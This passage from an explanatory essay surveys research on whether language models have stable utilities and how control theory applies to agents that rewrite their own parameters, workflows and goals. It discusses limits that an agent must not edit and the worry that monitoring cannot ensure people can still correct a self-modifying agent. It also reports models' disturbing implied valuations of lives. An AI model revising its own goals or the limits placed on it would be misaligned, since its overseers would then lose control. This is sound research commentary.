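The language model's chance of picking $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, $z$ is 1 and the model should pick $x$ 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. If the fitted formula also predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, one ranking describes the answers well.

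Mazeika and colleagues did this for 23 models and found that the fit improved with size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When a question had no fixed options, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the method.

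A model's choice between uncertain prospects depends on its expectations as well as its values, and fitting the choices alone can confuse the two. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then look for the cost function that would make the decision optimal given those probabilities.

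A good fit also doesn't show that a different questionnaire would produce the same ranking. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys that compare a model's values with those of various human cultures. Such surveys assume that the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design, that answers on a few issues predict answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make the model take a given culture's view. The measurements were too unstable to support these assumptions.

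### Content and presentation

Two experiments from the second half of 2026 show where the instability lies. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, start from how a model picks its next token, meaning a word or part of a word. It computes a score $u_i$ for every token $i$ and picks token $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

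where the "temperature" $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Economists have long used the same formula for consumers, with hidden utilities in place of the scores. If a model must answer with a single letter, a researcher with access to its internals can read the scores directly. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven models and estimated the probabilities of five others from their answers. The sample ran from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, and none of the models reasoned before answering.

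Each of the twelve models chose between investments described only by expected return and standard deviation. All twelve favoured the investment with the higher return and lower risk whenever one option had both, and eleven ranked triples of investments consistently more than 95% of the time. All were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Their fitted utility functions imply that, between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 25%, Ministral 3 would take the safer investment and the smaller Qwen 3 model the riskier one.

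Features that shouldn't matter affected the models' choices. In one test, options A and B were the same investment. A model that chose each letter with equal probability would score 1, and one that always chose the same letter would score 0. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. This bias is harmless when the investments are identical, but it can also tip a close decision between different ones. Buchanan and Foster then added a third investment that was worse than both others on return and risk. A score of 1 would mean that the odds between the original two stayed the same, as they should have. Scores ranged from 0.92 for a small Llama model to 0.12 for Gemma 4, and in a comparison that scores 0.12, the odds change about fifteenfold. The models mostly kept the same order of preference after such changes, but the strength of their preferences shifted.

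On moral questions, models often lack even a stable ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short stories, each about the violation of a different moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. They tested seven principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which produced 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking, far more than expected by chance, since coin tosses would produce a ranking without cycles about once in 400 tries. But in only 8 sets did the model follow its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of departures from a single ranking, in 26 of 30 cases, and in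 one of them it almost reversed Grok's ranking.

After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severities and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But averaging can produce a consistent ranking that a model follows in neither order. Suppose that when a model reads the stories in one order, it calls A worse than B 90% of the time and B worse than C 90% of the time, but A worse than C only 40% of the time, which is a cycle. In the other order, the figures are 40%, 40% and 90%, which is a cycle in the opposite direction. All three averages are 65%, which ranks A worst, then B, then C.

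Averaging an option's scores over both orders is reasonable if coming first adds the same amount every time, because averaging then removes that bias. Buchanan and Foster rely on this to correct most of their results. Some of the reversals that Wasson and colleagues found may come from this kind of bias in models whose rankings are otherwise stable. But for three of the four models with a consistent average ranking, that ranking matched none of the twelve sets of choices used to compute it, so it would be a poor guide to what the model tells a user, who sees the options in only one order.

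Both experiments recorded the answer before the model could reason, which probably makes the models look worse than they are in normal use. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several model families on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and models that reasoned first violated them less. With reasoning on, a small Qwen 3 model came close to maximising expected winnings, but after a prompt describing mild fear it never gambled. In an illustration from the paper, the model recognises in its reasoning that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user wants to see fear.

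A model that acts afraid on request is following an instruction, and the request is evidence of what the user wants, so this last case isn't an inconsistency in the way that a preference for the letter A is. The shopping experiments in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) include both kinds of influence. Models chose between a premium product and an ordinary one, and they chose the premium one more than three times as often when the purchase was called a special treat instead of a normal purchase. A shopper who mentions a treat may well want the better product. But paying with a gift card instead of a bank account also raised the premium share, by 36%, and the payment method is much weaker evidence of what the shopper wants. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity in games where a model divides money between itself and someone else. Most models split it equally, but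 hiding the social context changed their choices.

### A prize that made no difference

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model's ranking affects anything besides its answers to questions about rankings. They used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. Three domains consisted of lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth consisted of government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain. Accuracy was 92.1% for policies, so the models' choices can't be explained by a preference for the larger number of lives alone. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, describes the rankings as mostly sensible,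 with elephants above cockroaches, but they also put people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt presented the task as a contest in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which weren't shown the prizes, read each of the 8,400 resulting pairs in both orders and judged which text was better.

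If the ranking worked as a motive, the texts written for a highly ranked outcome should have won clearly more than half of the time. They won 51.2%, and in none of the 28 combinations of model and task did they win significantly more than half. Zhou and Ackerman used the same judges to test other changes to the prompt:

| Text that might win | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
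| Highly ranked outcome as prize | Low-ranked outcome as prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to try hard | Same prompt without the plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome as prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Highly ranked outcome as prize | Ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

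So the models could write better texts, and the judges could tell. The plea to try hard made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer. Replacing a low-ranked prize with a highly ranked one added 0.3 and 1.6 words, which is consistent with chance. The difference in quality didn't grow with the gap in utility between outcomes, and letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't change the result. The intervals don't rule out an effect of three or four percentage points, but that would be small compared with the effect of asking the models to try hard.

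A defender of expected utility has a possible reply. Suppose that a model which puts in effort $e$ wins with probability $p(e)$, that the effort costs it $c(e)$, and that the prize is worth $u$. A maximiser picks the $e$ that makes

$$p(e)\,u - c(e)$$

as large as possible. If effort costs a language model nothing, it will do its best for any prize it values at all, and a comparison between a good prize and a better one will show no difference. But such a model would also write better for a valued prize than for none, and a plea to try hard would add nothing. Neither was the case. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a contest with nothing at stake, and the plea improved texts although the prize in both versions of that test was funding for a children's hospital.

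The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. They didn't ignore such promises altogether, since they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and removed outright refusals before judging. The drop in quality may therefore be a weaker form of refusal rather than a sign that the models weigh outcomes.

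### Idle utilities or a habit of answering

These results are consistent with two views. One is that models do have utilities, but a writing contest with an imaginary sponsor doesn't engage them. The other is that a consistent ranking is a regularity in how models answer a certain kind of question and doesn't lead them to act. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give one reason to expect such a regularity: the training data include economics textbooks and many accounts of how people make economic decisions. They warn against concluding from textbook answers that models are the rational agents economics describes.

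If models have utilities that are idle in some tasks, other tasks should reveal them. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for such tasks in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), because a model can't pursue a bad goal strategically unless its preferences affect what it does. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but the effects on how well they performed tasks were mixed or absent. Recommending a donation is close to stating a preference, so that result would fit either view. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives the idle-utility view better support. Models in that study worked on a multi-step task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it.

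*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' answers on preference tests with their behavior in games played over several rounds. The fifteen tests, ten established and five new, measured how much the models value their own payoff, a partner's payoff, equality and the environment. The models also played three games of up to five rounds against a partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. In one game, each player gets ten tokens a round and can contribute some of them to a common pot. Each contributed token might return 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.6 to the partner, so contributing lowers the player's own payoff but raises the total. The other two games involve preventing a shared loss and harvesting a resource that can collapse.

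A model may contribute little because it gives little weight to its partner's payoff, because it doesn't look ahead, or because it repeats its last move. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the model's preferences together with its habits of choice, including how far ahead it plans, how much it discounts later rounds and how often it picks at random. On the fifteen tests, all three models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in every game that weight was close to zero. Short planning can't explain this difference, because even in the final rounds of all three games, where there was nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted.

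Preferences fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others, however, which counts against the idea that every ranking applies only to one set of questions. The games share something that the tests lack, perhaps just that a game casts the model as a player, whose usual aim is to score. Instructions could change these preferences, but the effect varied between games. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment, which should have been 1, was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.42 in the game about harvesting.

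For the quality of written work, the evidence favours the view that the rankings are just a consistent pattern in how models answer questions. That view goes too far as a general claim about language models, since it doesn't easily account for the persistence results or the predictions from one game to another. All these findings would fit a model that has several sets of preferences, each fairly consistent in one kind of situation, with the prompt determining which set applies. Such a model doesn't have a stable utility function over outcomes, because its ranking of them depends on the situation in which they are presented. The function could be made stable by letting utility depend on the situation as well, but if utility can depend on anything, it is compatible with any behaviour.

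Anyone who thinks that the utilities are real but don't always affect behavior should say beforehand which tasks they will affect. One test would be to fit utilities to a model's answers, as Zhou and Ackerman did, and then use them to predict how long the same model will persist at a task for each of many recipients. If persistence rose steadily with fitted utility, the ranking would be acting as a motive. If persistence fell only for recipients that developers had trained the model to avoid, a trained aversion would be enough to explain the drop. The test should include the strongest models, which Zhou and Ackerman left out because of their cost, and its tasks should be much longer than five rounds.

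## How far does control theory reach when the controller can rewrite itself?

Engineers can often use control theory to prove that a system will stay within limits, as with the shop's stock, even if the system has nothing like a utility function. Rational choice theory has no comparable tool, because a choice can be optimal without keeping anything within bounds. But control theory's standard proofs assume that a designer has fixed the controller, or at least the way it may change. Agents built on language models can retune their own parameters, switch methods, call other programs and revise their goals while they run. Some guarantees still hold if these changes are slow or stay within limits that the agent can't alter.

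### A quantity that keeps shrinking

Most proofs of stability use an idea from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Let $x$ be the distance between a system's state and its target. The engineer looks for a function $V(x)$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system runs. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction has such a function, namely its energy. If $V$ always falls, the system can't go round in circles, because it would have to return to an earlier value of $V$. If $V$ also falls at least in proportion to its size,

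$$\dot V(x) \le -\gamma\, V(x)$$

where the dot means rate of change, then it shrinks exponentially. With $\gamma$ at 0.7 per second, it at least halves every second. The engineer never has to compute the path itself.

Real systems seldom settle completely, because something keeps disturbing them. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes the usual extension, input-to-state stability. A system has this property if its distance from the target never exceeds the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting distance and fades away, and one that depends on the largest disturbance. The shop's stock loop qualifies. If demand departs from normal by at most 20 units a day and the stock starts $e_0$ units off target, the error after $t$ days is at most $|e_0|/2^t + 40$.

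### Time spent thinking

Take the simplest feedback rule, which removes a fraction $k$ of the error at each step:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t)$$

Each step multiplies the error by $1-k$, so the error dies out for any gain $k$ between 0 and 2. Now suppose the controller needs one step to process its measurement, so that it corrects the previous error instead of the present one:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-1)$$

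Substituting $x(t) = z^t$ gives $z^2 - z + k = 0$. When the gain $k$ is above ¼, both solutions are complex numbers of size $\sqrt{k}$, so the error shrinks only if $k$ is below 1. With a gain of 1.5 and prompt feedback, an error of 100 becomes −50, 25 and −12.5. With late feedback, it becomes −50, −200, −125, 175 and 362.5. A gain of 1 removes the error in one step when feedback is prompt, but makes it oscillate forever when feedback is late. Longer delays lower the limit on the gain, to about 0.62 for two steps and 0.15 for ten.

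In the shop, the highest stable gain falls from 0.4 to 0.2 if the program uses yesterday's stock count. A rule with a gain of 0.3 is stable with today's count, but becomes unstable if the program spends a day analysing the same figures more carefully. Thinking time can therefore determine whether a feedback loop works at all, whereas an economist would naturally treat it as a deduction from the payoff.

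A language model may take seconds to answer, while a motor controller must react within milliseconds. Du and Chan therefore recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts the targets and settings of a fast conventional controller. If a call to the model fails, the fast controller keeps its last settings.

### Controllers that tune themselves

Engineers have worked on controllers that change themselves since the 1950s. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace much of the early interest to autopilots, because a fast aircraft meets such varied conditions that no single gain suits them all. An early solution, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusts a controller parameter $\theta$ in whatever direction reduces the error $e$:

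$$\dot\theta = -k\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}$$

Adjusting the controller as it runs adds a second feedback loop around the first. Delay can destabilize this loop too, if the adjustments lag too far behind the measurements. From the 1960s, engineers replaced the original adjustment rule with rules derived from Lyapunov functions, so each rule came with a proof of stability.

In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues showed that these proofs were fragile. The proofs assumed that the designer had the right form of model and was missing only a few numbers. Small disturbances, or fast dynamics that the model left out, could break the guarantee. In the shop, for example, this can happen if the program raises its gain a little each morning, in proportion to the square of the stock error. If demand is perfectly steady, the error vanishes and the gain settles, but with ordinary random variation in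 demand the error never stays at zero, so the gain keeps rising. Once the gain passes 0.4, the errors grow, which makes the gain rise faster.

One remedy is to keep the adjustable parameter within a range that the designer chooses in advance. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that a method of this kind keeps the whole system bounded, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the one Rohrs used. Earlier remedies had mostly been qualitative or local, and it took three decades to get this global guarantee for a system with a single state variable.

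A controller that learns also has to decide how much to experiment. Suppose the shop's program doesn't know whether demand is $100-5p$ or $160-10p$. Both curves give 40 sales at €12, so while the stock sits at its target and the price stays at €12, the program can't learn which is right. The choice of gain depends on the answer, because the highest stable gain is 0.4 for the first curve and 0.2 for the second. Charging €13 for a day would help distinguish the curves, which give 35 and 30 sales at that price, but it would push the stock off target.

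The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this problem dual control in 1960. Each action steers the system and also affects what the controller will learn, so a good controller must combine probing with caution. Machine learning researchers call this trade-off exploration versus exploitation. In principle, the Bellman equation solves it if the state includes the controller's beliefs about the unknown numbers. But this makes it a planning problem with partial observation, and exact solutions to such problems quickly come to require too much computation. Annaswamy and Fradkov call the right mix of probing and caution the "grand goal" of adaptive control.

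### Does a good controller need a model of its world?

An adaptive controller of this kind has an explicit model with a few unknown numbers. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which later became known as the good regulator theorem. Their regulator responds to a system so that some outcome is as predictable as possible. They measured predictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain. They proved only that, among the regulators that minimise entropy, the simplest always respond to the same system state with the same action.

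The good regulator theorem proves much less than its slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the result covers only regulators that aren't needlessly complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that the "model" may be a constant function. A regulator that does the same thing in every state would therefore count as a model of its system.

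The internal model principle of Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham (1976) is more precise. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that cancels a whole class of disturbances perfectly must contain a copy of the process that generates them. The shop's loop left the stock at 160 after a permanent rise in demand. Integral action fixed this because the new level of demand was constant, and a running total can hold a constant value. To cancel a weekly cycle in demand, the controller would need a component that can oscillate with a period of seven days. However, the principle needs strong assumptions, and it requires a model only of the disturbances, which may be far simpler than the world.

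Virgo and colleagues repaired the good regulator theorem by changing what "model" means. They call a system a good regulator if, from suitable starting points, it keeps itself and its environment within some acceptable set of states forever. An observer can then match each internal state of the regulator with all the environment states that can occur alongside it while regulation succeeds. These sets behave like beliefs, because after an action and a sensor reading, the new set includes every environment state that the old set, the action and the reading allow. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop, their example, has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. The theorem covers it as well as a detective whose beliefs change with every clue, and an observer has to judge how seriously to take the interpretation.

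Richens and colleagues asked what must be true of an agent that can achieve many different goals. They assume a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, which the agent can observe completely and where it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. They also assume that the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

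Suppose we don't know how often a robot's gripper manages to lift a box. We give the robot a choice of two tasks. It can press the left button and then lift the box in at most $k$ of 100 attempts, or press the right button and then lift it in more than $k$. If the true success rate is 70%, a perfect agent presses the right button for every $k$ up to 69 and the left button from 70 onwards. The switching point gives away the success rate, although the robot never states a probability. Richens and colleagues proved that this kind of questioning can recover any transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

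$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.7$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 0.07. They also tested a simplified method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This result complements rational choice theory. Savage's theorem lets us attribute beliefs to any agent whose choices are coherent, even one that knows nothing about its surroundings. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent is competent, and recover a model of its actual environment from its policy. The agent must be competent at goals that take several steps, because they also proved that an agent can be optimal at one-step goals while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.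 *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and observe only part of their environment.

These theorems describe agents that are already good at their tasks. An agent that is still learning its environment may not yet contain such a model, and an agent in a changing environment may contain an outdated one. The theorems also don't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

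### Five levels of self-modification

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply control theory to agents that can change more than a few numbers. They define agency as authority to alter the control system while it is running. An agent may be able to change its parameters, its choice of controller, its workflow (how modules for sensing, forecasting and planning connect) and its goal. By this definition, a program that follows a fixed rule without human help is autonomous but has no agency. Each of the five levels includes the powers of the levels below it:

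| Level | What the agent can change | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The program follows a fixed pricing rule |
| 2 | Parameters and memory | It retunes its own gain |
| 3 | Which ready-made controller or tool to use | It switches between the stock loop and the profit maximiser |
| 4 | The workflow | It inserts a demand forecaster before the pricing rule |
| 5 | The goal and the design | It replaces the target of 200 units |

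Engineers know conditions under which each kind of change is safe by itself, but the changes interact and can be unsafe together. Suppose a system has two errors, $x$ and $y$. Controller A replaces $x$ with $2y$ and sets $y$ to zero. Controller B replaces $y$ with $2x$ and sets $x$ to zero. Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with B from the errors (1, 0), the errors become (0, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 8), with the nonzero error doubling at every step.

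An agent that sees the present errors would never alternate like this. At (4, 0) it would pick A, which removes both errors immediately. But suppose its information is one step old. When the errors are (0, 2), it still sees (1, 0), so it picks A, the better controller for (1, 0), and the errors become (4, 0). It then sees (0, 2), so it picks B, the better controller for (0, 2), and the errors become (0, 8). The agent always makes the best choice for the data it has, yet the errors grow without limit. Using either controller for two steps in a row would have removed them. Eslami and Yu argue more generally that a decision rule can be "locally rational" and still destabilise the loop.

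Their first theorem covers adaptation and switching. Each controller has a Lyapunov function $V$, which shrinks at a rate of at least $\gamma$ while the parameters stay still. Adaptation at speed $\rho$ slows this by up to $L_\theta\rho$, where $L_\theta$ measures how sensitive $V$ is to the parameters. A switch of controller also means a switch to another function, which can multiply $V$ by up to $\nu$. So $V$ shrinks between switches and may jump at each one. It shrinks overall if the average time between switches, $\tau_a$, is long enough:

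$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L_\theta\,\rho}$$

Faster adaptation therefore requires rarer switching. Delay works the same way. A total delay of $\bar\tau$, from sensing, reasoning and calls to other tools, lowers the rate by up to $\beta\bar\tau$. A second theorem covers all the changes together. It treats $\gamma$ as a "stability budget", and the combined costs have to stay below it:

$$L_\theta\rho + \frac{\ln\nu}{\tau_a} + \beta\bar\tau + \frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_c} + L_d\eta < \gamma$$

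The terms on the left are penalties for adapting parameters, switching controllers, delay, rearranging the workflow, and revising goals and designs. $\nu_c$ and $\tau_c$ are the workflow's counterparts of $\nu$ and $\tau_a$, while $L_d$ and $\eta$ are the counterparts of $L_\theta$ and $\rho$ for goals and designs. A designer can limit the switching penalty by letting the agent change controller only when the alternative looks better by a set margin.

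Eslami and Yu illustrate the budget with a small simulated system with two controllers. In one run, the agent adapts slowly, has a delay of 0.03 seconds and waits four seconds between switches. In the other, it adapts fast, has a delay of 0.2 seconds and waits 0.4 seconds between switches.

| | Patient agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Available rate $\gamma$ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
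| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin left | +0.217 | −4.662 |
| Outcome | Settles at the target | Diverges |

The outcomes agree with the budget, but they are weak evidence for it. The published equation for the simulated system doesn't contain the adaptive parameter, so the largest term in the hasty agent's budget can't have affected the result. The value of $\gamma$ is also doubtful. It is the slowest rate of decay under the second controller without the delayed feedback term. If we add that term and set the delay to zero, the slowest rate falls to about 0.10. $V$ scales with the square of the distance, so it can then shrink at a rate of at most about 0.20, which is less than the patient agent's delay and switching terms combined. That agent reached its target, but on these figures the theorem didn't guarantee that it would.

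The second theorem also has a flaw as stated. It requires $V$ to be at least some fixed multiple of the squared size of the agent's whole state, including its parameters and goal variables, but also to shrink towards zero while those parameters and goal variables stay fixed. Both conditions can hold only if the fixed values are zero. The first theorem avoids this problem by comparing $V$ only with the state of the controlled system. Comparing $V$ only with the controlled system and the agent's memory would fix the second theorem, since the rest of the proof would still work.

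More basically, both theorems assume that the system has the same resting point under every controller, set of parameters and goal. A level 5 agent violates this assumption when it moves the target stock from 200 to 150. An engineer can treat the move as a disturbance, but only if they know in advance how far the target can move.

### Constants that nobody has measured

Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants in their conditions may be hard to verify when a language model makes the decisions. Engineers can estimate such constants for an aircraft from physics and flight tests, but there is no known limit on how much a small change in a language model's input can change its decision. Eslami and Yu also describe the budget as conservative, so a system may be stable even if it exceeds it. They consider only one agent. If separate agents controlled the learning rate, the switching and the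 goals, each would use up part of the same margin, and none could check the total alone.

Du and Chan found the same gap across the research on language models in control systems. They write the model's chosen setting as the ideal setting plus an error. If the fast controller is input-to-state stable and the error has a known limit, the system stays within a known distance of its target. But a language model can be confident when it is wrong, so nobody can read its error rate from the probabilities it assigns to its answers, and no current method provides the uniform limit the proof needs. Guarantees are strongest when the model writes control code that engineers verify before use, as in the LLM4PLC system for industrial controllers, and weakest when a model controls a robot's movements directly, as in Google's RT-2.

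Researchers can test what a language model's inputs make it do without modelling its internals. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use two definitions from control theory. An output is reachable from a given starting conversation if some input leads to it. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if every output in the range is reachable from every starting conversation. In practice they require this for only 90% of starting conversations and allow a small margin of error, and they derive how many samples are enough to estimate the range.

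In one experiment, three small models had to write stories with a requested formality score between 0 and 1, as measured by another program. After each attempt, the user's message gave the requested score and the score achieved. Without worked examples, none of the models was controllable over the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were, but SmolLM3-3B wasn't. The models often overshot the requested score, as a feedback loop does when its gain is too high.

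Controllability also requires only that some input leads to each output, and asking for an output may not produce it. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, given no examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random scores would miss by 0.33. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and controllability improved with size, so newer systems may do much better. The guarantees hold only for the chosen prompts, starting conversations and measuring program, and a model that updated itself after the test would need a new test.

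### Does alignment need control theory?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment, because current methods mostly produce observations about particular models and provide few general guarantees. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to regulation, and wants researchers to state which layer each safety measure acts on and how the layers affect each other.

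A toy example connects two of the layers. Training changes a model's weights $w$ through a correction $u$, with some random noise, and a safety score $y$ depends on the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$$

If the noise terms $\xi$ and $v$ are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, the trainer's best strategy is to estimate the weights from the score with a standard method, the Kalman filter, and make a correction proportional to the estimate. But the example assumes that the score depends on the weights in a simple, known way, and that the weights change only through noise and the trainer's corrections. The second assumption fails for an agent that can modify itself, because the agent also changes the weights.

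Perrier anticipates the objection that large models are too complex for such methods, and replies that robust and stochastic control exist to handle uncertainty. They do, but a robust controller works for every error up to a stated size, and nobody can yet state that size for language models. To the objection that an optimiser will exploit any flaw in its formal objective, Perrier replies that this affects every method based on optimisation, and that robust techniques can allow for it. They can do so only if the designer can say how wrong the objective might be. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe training on human ratings as a control loop, with the ratings as feedback and the learning algorithm as the controller. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't supply a Lyapunov function, which would show that the loop is stable.

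*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a problem specific to self-modifying agents. A safety test examines the agent's current policy, but long-run safety depends on the learning system that exists after the agent has changed itself. Monitoring the agent while it runs doesn't show that people will still be able to correct it later. Eslami and Yu partly address this by treating the agent's changes to itself as part of the system they analyse. But their proofs require limits on how fast and how far those changes go, and something has to enforce them.

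Perrier's case is therefore strongest where people can enforce limits from outside the model. Suppose a language model chooses the shop's target stock each morning, and ordinary code rejects any target outside 180 to 220. The gain stays at 0.1, and demand stays between $80-5p$ and $120-5p$. Stock that starts at 200 then remains between 140 and 260, whatever targets the model picks each morning. The proof uses no facts about the language model, so it holds even though nobody can measure the model's error. It does assume that the model can't edit the permitted range, the gain or the code that enforces them.

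## Can rationality be defined relative to an agent's hardware and time?

A perfect decision is of little use if it comes too late, so a standard of rationality for real agents has to account for the machine that makes the decision. Russell and Subramanian do this by judging the agent's program instead of its individual choices. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average over a given class of environments.

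### The best program for a machine

In a chess tournament, a perfectly rational player would always make the move with the highest expected score. A simple program can find this move by searching every line of play to the end, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would lose every game by running out of time. It is rational only in the sense that it would eventually return the right answer.

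Bounded optimality counts the lost game against the program. Let $M$ be the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $p(E)$ the probability of meeting environment $E$. Let $V(l, M, E)$ be the utility of everything that happens when $M$ runs program $l$ in $E$, including what happens while the program is still thinking. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_E p(E)\, V(l, M, E)$$

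The utility function here belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain it. Because a machine has finite memory, it can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best, but it can be hard to find. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and nobody knows which of them plays the best chess.

### Sorting letters against the clock

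Russell and Subramanian therefore worked out the best program for a simpler machine, which sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. It has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. It can choose from a set of neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. It can also run several in a row and, when time runs out, use the answer from the most accurate one that has finished.

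If the arrival time of the next letter is known exactly, the machine should run the most accurate network that can finish by then. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, it should run the network with the highest accuracy minus time penalty. A single network is enough in both cases, but not when letters arrive at random.

Suppose a quick network takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, a slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 95% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The quick network alone sorts 54% of letters correctly, because it finishes in time for 90% of them. The slow one alone sorts 57% correctly, because it finishes in time for 60%. Running the quick network and then the slow one sorts 71.5% correctly. The machine has only the quick answer if the next letter arrives after 1 to 5 seconds, which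 happens 40% of the time, and has the slow answer if it arrives later, which happens 50% of the time.

Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that find the best sequence for any list of networks. In a simulation with forty networks, the machine did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence earned about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrivals became more irregular.

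The proof covers only sequences of ready-made networks, a small part of what the machine could run. It also assumes the designer knows the networks' accuracy and the pattern of arrivals. A designer can learn the networks and their accuracy from examples with a small, calculable loss, but this happens outside the agent. For an agent that learns while it acts, Russell and Subramanian concede that there may be no stable best configuration. A program that is too small will have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

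### Optimal on a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is also fragile, because a trivial coding trick or a slightly different chip can change which program is best. Computer scientists had met the same difficulty when comparing algorithms, and they dealt with it by ignoring constant factors in speed. Russell and Subramanian borrowed this solution. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

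$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

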